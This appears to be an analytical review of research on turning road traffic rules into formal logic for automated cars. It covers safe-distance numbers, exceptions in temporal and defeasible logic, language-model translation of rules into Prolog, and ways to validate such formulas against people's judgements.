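Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, list similar phrases from existing traffic rules, such as "slow down" and "only when necessary". Maierhofer and colleagues look for the missing numbers in statutes, court decisions and the Vienna Convention. For a safe distance, the answer depends heavily on where one looks. These are the smallest permissible gaps on a motorway when both cars drive at 108 km/h:

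| Where the number comes from | Gap |
|---|---|
| Maierhofer's formula, reaction time 0.3 s | 11.1 m |
| Maierhofer's formula, reaction time 1 s | 32.1 m |
| German schedule of fines, limit below which higher fines begin | 27 m |
| Chinese motorway regulations | 100 m |

A driver who stays 20 metres behind the car ahead satisfies the formula with the short reaction time but could still be fined in Germany. That reaction time suits a computer better than a person, so 27 metres may be more than an automated car needs, but a court or legislature would have to decide that.

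Wan, Wang and colleagues used the 100-metre limit when they tested formalised Chinese rules in a driving simulator (*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, 2024). For a rule against changing lanes repeatedly, they required at least 10 seconds between two changes in the same direction. They note that the rule would be subjective without such a number, and that whoever issues the rule can adjust the number.

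Controlling a car requires less precise rules than deciding a court case. Prakken, whose study of Dutch traffic law Collenette and colleagues cite, pointed out that engineers don't have to capture the full legal meaning of a vague term, as long as their policy keeps the car within the law. If it is unclear whether the minimum distance is 20 or 30 metres, a car that stays 40 metres away complies either way, but a monitor that issues fines needs an exact limit.

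However, a car can be too cautious. Police in California once stopped a Google car that was driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the speed for safety. A single article of Dutch law forbids both endangering and impeding traffic, so a car that avoids one offence by a wide margin may commit the other.

Some duties concern attention, and adding a number would not make them checkable. Irvine and colleagues propose a sentence template for traffic rules with the parts IF, MUST and UNLESS. It can express that a driver must "be aware that" visibility is impaired when other vehicles use fog lights, but they accept that nobody can verify such a duty. The instruction in rule 170 of the Highway Code to watch out for road users can't be verified either. An engineer could replace it with a duty to slow down near pedestrians, which a monitor can check, but that would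 be a different rule.

### Exceptions in temporal logic

Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, distinguish exceptions from violations. In an exception, a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it. In a violation, a driver breaks a rule that does apply. Their example is a car waiting at a red light in Germany when an ambulance on an emergency call comes up behind it. With shorter names, their formula is

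G((at_junction ∧ red) → ((line_ahead ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority_behind ∧ crosses_line)))

The part before "or" is the ordinary duty to stop. The part after it allows the car to cross the stop line if a priority vehicle is behind it.

Suppose the car needs one second to roll from its waiting position to the line. During that second the line is still ahead, but the car is neither stopped nor crossing. The formula is therefore false of a driver who is making way for the ambulance. Moving the ambulance into the condition avoids this:

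G((at_junction ∧ red ∧ ¬priority_behind) → (line_ahead ∧ stopped))

But the new version suspends the whole duty while the ambulance is behind the car, so it would allow the car to drive into cross traffic. A better formula would need another predicate, such as one that is true only when the car moves no further than it must to make way for the ambulance.

Each additional exception requires another edit to the formula. If a police officer at the junction signals the car to stay where it is, for example, the formula needs an exception to the exception.

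### Rules that defeat other rules

Legislators usually state a rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Defeasible deontic logic preserves this arrangement. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override the conclusion of a weaker one. "Deontic" refers to duties, for which the logic has three operators: O for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, formalise rule 140 in three lines. With shorter names, they are:

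- r140: ⇒ F overtake
- r140exc: clear_view, safe ⇒ P overtake
- r140exc > r140

Since r140 has no conditions, it forbids overtaking by default. The exception r140exc permits overtaking if the view is clear and the manoeuvre is safe, and the last line gives the exception priority over the ban.

Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues later applied this rule and four others to a simulated car about to pass a long vehicle (*Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, 2023). At the moment they examined, the program had established that overtaking was safe but not that the view was clear, so it returned a prohibition. When the missing fact was added, it returned a permission.

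The temporal formula G(overtake → (clear_view ∧ safe)) and the defeasible version give the same answers if every fact is known, but the defeasible version is easier to extend. To let a police officer wave drivers past an obstacle, an engineer adds one rule and ranks it above r140, without changing the existing lines.

However, the encoding of rule 140 causes a problem when several bans apply. The word "unless" in the rule lifts only rule 140's own ban, but r140exc grants permission to overtake. Suppose a separate rule forbids overtaking on a stretch with a solid line, and a driver there has a clear view and could overtake safely. One rule then supports a prohibition (F) and another a permission (P), with no ranking between them. The logic is sceptical, meaning that it draws no conclusion from an unresolved conflict, so the program would return neither a prohibition nor a permission, even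 though the solid line still prohibits overtaking. To avoid this, someone has to add a ranking between the two rules. In temporal logic, separate bans can be combined without a ranking, but exceptions take extra work.

Dutch law contains a conflict of this kind. Drivers must not block a junction, but they must also obey a police officer, who may order them to stop there. Another article gives officers' instructions priority over signs and rules. In other cases the statute does not rank the rules. For example, drivers who reverse or change lanes must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary rules of priority. Until the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2002 that the duty to give way prevails, an engineer formalising both rules would have had to guess which took precedence.

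Prakken proposed writing traffic law as ranked rules, as legislators do, and having a program convert them into rules with explicit exceptions. Engineers could then trace each rule to its article and still check a design against a version that needs no ranking. Chan, Li and colleagues go further in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, combining time, duties and defeasible rules in one logic. It lets the person responsible for an act differ from the person who performs it, which would suit a rule that makes a driver answerable for a child's seat belt.

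### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Prakken considered such logics well suited to the structure of Dutch traffic law, which is fairly precise and rarely refers to a driver's state of mind. He had doubts about vague terms and unforeseen exceptions. A program can apply an exception only if somebody has written it down. Dutch law also has a general ban on causing danger, which overrides more specific rules whenever following them would be dangerous. A rule such as "danger ⇒ F proceed" is easy to write, but the program must still recognise danger.

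Prakken also expected little help from programs that argue from earlier court cases, because Dutch decisions on accidents are too few and too inconsistent to determine what a moving car should do. He observed that people sometimes break a rule in a way that society accepts, for example by passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but no traffic is coming. He concluded that legal rules should guide a car's behaviour but not be the only influence on it.

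Prakken compared three ways to build a law-abiding car: checking its design in advance, letting it reason about the law while driving, and training it on examples. He thought all three need a formal version of the law, if only so that engineers know what to test. For the vague parts of the law, he recommended that government and industry, possibly with insurers, work out standards.

This is compatible with Maierhofer and colleagues' approach, as long as they treat their numbers as a proposed standard and not as the meaning of the law. The disagreement is about how many situations the standard would leave unresolved. A car can stop and call for help if these are mostly freak events, but it would have to do so constantly if they include every broken-down van in a narrow street.

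### Duties, advice and custom

Under Rule 219 of the Highway Code, drivers making way for an emergency vehicle should avoid mounting the kerb. Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) explain in *Code, Culture, and Concrete* that breaking a "should" rule is not an offence in itself but can count as evidence against the driver in a later court case.

The formula G ¬on_kerb would turn this advice into an absolute ban, while leaving the rule out would allow the car onto the pavement whenever that was convenient. The template from Irvine and colleagues offers only MUST and MUST NOT, and the three operators for obligation, prohibition and permission cannot express advice either. Collenette and colleagues avoid this problem by using "must" and "should" labels in their Prolog rules.

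Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, also allow a car to break binding rules for a reason, such as being short of time. It may also speed if the cars around it are speeding. As in *Mind the Gaps*, a separate program later decides whether to excuse the violation. Each car starts with a number of points and loses some for every confirmed violation. The fewer points it has left, the less readily it breaks a rule.

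This describes many human drivers fairly well, but it lets a car break a rule whenever the benefit outweighs the penalty. A car that still had all its points could therefore choose to speed. An approval authority would probably accept the part that excuses a car for making way for an ambulance but reject the part that lets it speed to save time.

Drivers also follow unwritten customs, which vary between countries. In a survey of 8,971 people in 15 countries, 88 per cent agreed that the road has unwritten rules. Rule 110 of the Highway Code allows drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know that they are there. Tennant and colleagues report that British drivers routinely flash them to invite somebody to go first, while in Italy a flash can replace the horn. Suppose an automated car waits at a junction and an approaching driver flashes. If the predicate *gives_way* is true of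 that driver, the car follows British custom against the wording of the code, and in Italy it may pull out in front of somebody who was warning it. If the predicate is false, the car sits still while the other driver waits for it to move.

Road authorities are starting with rules that raise none of these questions. Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen (2025), in *Digital twin use cases*, a report for the Conference of European Directors of Roads, asked road operators which regulations they most wanted in machine-readable form. Their first choices included speed limits, road markings, temporary regulations and one-way or no-entry rules. A car could use such data to look up the limit on a stretch of road, but not to work out whether a flash of headlights is an invitation to go. Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen expect physical signs to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, so legislators will also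 have to decide what applies when a sign and the database conflict.

### Changing the rules instead

If the rules are too vague for machines, legislators could rewrite them. Tennant and colleagues quote a computer scientist at a self-driving car company who wanted to know in advance how courts would interpret a rule, and asked why the law should not adopt the company's new rules if they were good. They also describe a 2019 call by McDermid and others for a complete, machine-readable Digital Highway Code. It would specify, for example, when a car may cross the central line to get round an obstacle and what it should do at a broken traffic light. Precise rules could also benefit people. For example, a minimum distance for passing cyclists would be much easier to enforce if it were a number.

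Tennant and colleagues object that road rules distribute space and risk among different groups, so engineers should not settle them alone. They note that motoring organisations advertised inside the covers of the first edition of the Highway Code in 1931, and that the Code's architect was vice-chairman of one of these organisations. In the United States, campaigns by motoring interests turned people who crossed the street where they liked into "jaywalkers". A code written for automated cars could similarly pressure pedestrians to behave more predictably, or even to carry electronic tags. Tennant and colleagues don't oppose new rules, but they want a democratic debate about them.

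For example, suppose a rule lets a car proceed if the nearest pedestrian is at least two seconds from its path. Raising the figure to four seconds makes cars wait more often, while lowering it to one makes pedestrians hesitate at the kerb. Both versions are equally precise, and logic provides no reason to prefer either. But an engineer who leaves the law unchanged and writes "two seconds" into a predicate makes the same choice less publicly. Keeping the law's present wording therefore doesn't avoid the political question, whereas publishing the numbers would at least let people argue about them.

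### Translation by language models

Formalising rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In TR2MTL, the 2024 framework for translating rules into MTL, a language model reasons step by step and a person checks the result. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that TR2MTL achieved strong accuracy on a curated set of rules.

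Zin and colleagues wanted to formalise rules without a person doing the translation, so they had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules into Prolog. The rules came from German court decisions about a single traffic sign, the solid white line. Their method uses one long prompt with four stages. The model identifies who must do what and under which conditions, describes the scene including facts implicit in the rule, writes the Prolog code, and presents everything in a fixed format with an explanation. They compared this method with two simpler ones that gave the model nineteen worked examples but no stages.

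| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages, ordinary wording | 15 |
| Worked examples, ordinary wording | 12 |
| Worked examples, simplified wording | 11 |

The four-stage method led by only three rules, so a different set of twenty might have produced a different gap. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better. An error rate of one rule in four is still far too high for a car that drives without supervision.

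One of their examples forbids a driver to overtake by using the oncoming lane if a solid white line separates the lanes. In shortened form, the translation is:

prohibited(overtake) if driving_on(driver, lane1), oncoming_lane(lane2, lane1), separated_by_line(lane1, line, lane2), solid_white(line) and the driver overtakes by using lane2.

This is a good rendering of the sentence, but whether it works depends on the facts the car supplies. Prolog treats a fact it cannot find as false, so if the map stores the line as separating lane 2 from lane 1, in that order, the condition fails and the program finds no prohibition. The same happens if the language model generates a new predicate such as *travelling_on* while the car's software supplies only *driving_on*. Zin and colleagues gave the model a list of sixty predicates to discourage this, but it could still add new ones, and they left checking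 those to future work.

Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded rule 140 with the prohibition as the default, so a missing fact has the opposite effect and leaves the prohibition in force. That is the better result for a rule about danger.

### Checking one translation against another

Wan and colleagues looked for errors by writing the rule on repeated lane changes both as a temporal formula and, separately, as a state machine. A model checker compared their results over sequences of up to 25 seconds, in one-second steps. It examined 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement.

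An earlier version of their formula failed this check. It prohibited any two changes to the left within ten seconds, even if the driver had moved back to the right in between. Suppose a driver moves left at second 0, right at second 4 and left again at second 8. This is a violation under the early formula but not under the state machine, because the driver never crossed two lanes in the same direction. Wan and colleagues corrected the formula. A check of this kind would probably have caught several of the mistakes in the British junction formulas, such as the stop-sign rule that no real car could satisfy.

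Comparing the two versions cannot catch a mistake that both share. Wan and colleagues used ten seconds in both, and they admit that nothing guarantees the state machine is accurate. They also decided that weaving left, right and left again within eight seconds does not break the rule. A police officer might disagree, and checking 16 million states would not show which reading is correct.

### Comparing a program with people

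Bhuiyan and colleagues compared their program's assessments of 40 simulated overtaking manoeuvres with those of 32 Australian licence holders, including eight driver trainers. Ten people watched a video of each manoeuvre and judged whether it was legal. They agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time in the 16 clear cases and 59 per cent of the time in the 24 borderline ones. Bhuiyan and colleagues had expected good results to be close to 100 per cent for clear cases and 50 per cent for borderline ones, where people could only guess.

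But a program with the wrong threshold can achieve exactly these ideal figures. Bhuiyan and colleagues illustrate their design with a calculated safe distance of 10 metres, borderline cases at 9 and 11 metres, and clear cases at 1 and 20. Suppose everyone who watches the videos believes the law requires 15 metres.

| Distance | Type of case | Program, limit 10 m | People, limit 15 m | Agreement |
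|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | clear | illegal | illegal | yes |
| 9 m | borderline | illegal | illegal | yes |
| 11 m | borderline | legal | illegal | no |
| 20 m | clear | legal | legal | yes |

In this example, the program agrees with the participants in 100 per cent of the clear cases and 50 per cent of the borderline ones. The borderline disagreements arise because the program's limit is five metres too low, not because anyone was guessing. The participants agree with each other every time, and reporting how often they did so would have distinguished the wrong limit from guessing.

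The 16 per cent disagreement in the clear cases is harder to explain. Bhuiyan and colleagues don't know why the participants decided as they did, but mention that details are hard to see on video. The participants were drivers and trainers, not lawyers, so their verdicts may reflect habit as much as law.

### Errors below the formula

The system of Bhuiyan and colleagues encodes rule 140 in three lines, but the Queensland overtaking rules as a whole need 694 hand-written queries to determine which facts are true. Most of the interpretation is therefore in the queries, where a lawyer reading the rules would not see it.

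One of the published predicates shows what can go wrong. Rule 143 restricts overtaking a long vehicle that is making a U-turn from the centre of the road. The program considers a vehicle to be at the centre if its lane number is smaller than the total number of lanes and at least as large as the total divided by the lane number, rounded down. On a road with three lanes, this correctly selects lane 2. Other roads give stranger results:

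| Lanes on the road | Lanes that count as the centre |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |

No vehicle on an ordinary two-lane road ever satisfies the predicate for being at the centre, so the restriction can never apply to a U-turn there, even though the rule itself may translate the statute perfectly. Testing on three-lane roads would not reveal the error, and neither would comparing two formulas that both use this predicate.

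Collenette and colleagues also leave the car to determine the facts, so a reviewer who approves only their rules has not approved the car's conclusions. The road model needs the same scrutiny. If it doesn't represent the edge of the carriageway, no formula about the kerb can detect a car that mounts it.

### A test with lawyers

Lawyers could settle much of this by judging a shared set of scenes. Each scene would be a short recording of traffic from above, with exact positions, the signs and markings, and anything else a court would want to know, such as rain or an ambulance. Traffic lawyers and judges from one country would say independently whether the driver acted lawfully, unlawfully or in a way the law leaves open, and cite the rule they relied on. Each research group would then run its own formulas, predicates and road model on the same scenes.

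The scenes should vary one quantity at a time, to show where the lawyers' verdicts change. For example, two cars might drive at 108 km/h with a gap that varies from 5 to 50 metres between scenes. If all the lawyers call 20 metres unlawful and 40 metres lawful but disagree about the gaps in between, any limit between 20 and 40 metres is consistent with the verdicts they agree on. A limit of 11.1 metres is too low, even if it was derived carefully, because it would allow the 20-metre gap. Other scenes should cover two-lane roads, missing lane markings and maps that store lanes in an unusual order, because predicates tend to fail in those cases.

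The reasons for a verdict matter as well as the verdict itself. A program might correctly classify overtaking before a bend as a violation, but only because it misread a lane marking. It would then miss the same violation on an unmarked road.

If the lawyers mostly agreed with each other and the formulas matched their judgements, that would support the attempt to take precise meanings from court decisions. If they agreed but kept citing circumstances for which no formula has a predicate, that would support Prakken's doubts. If they disagreed about everyday scenes, such as a car passing a cyclist on a narrow street, any number in the formula would be new law, and a parliament would be better suited than engineers to choose it.
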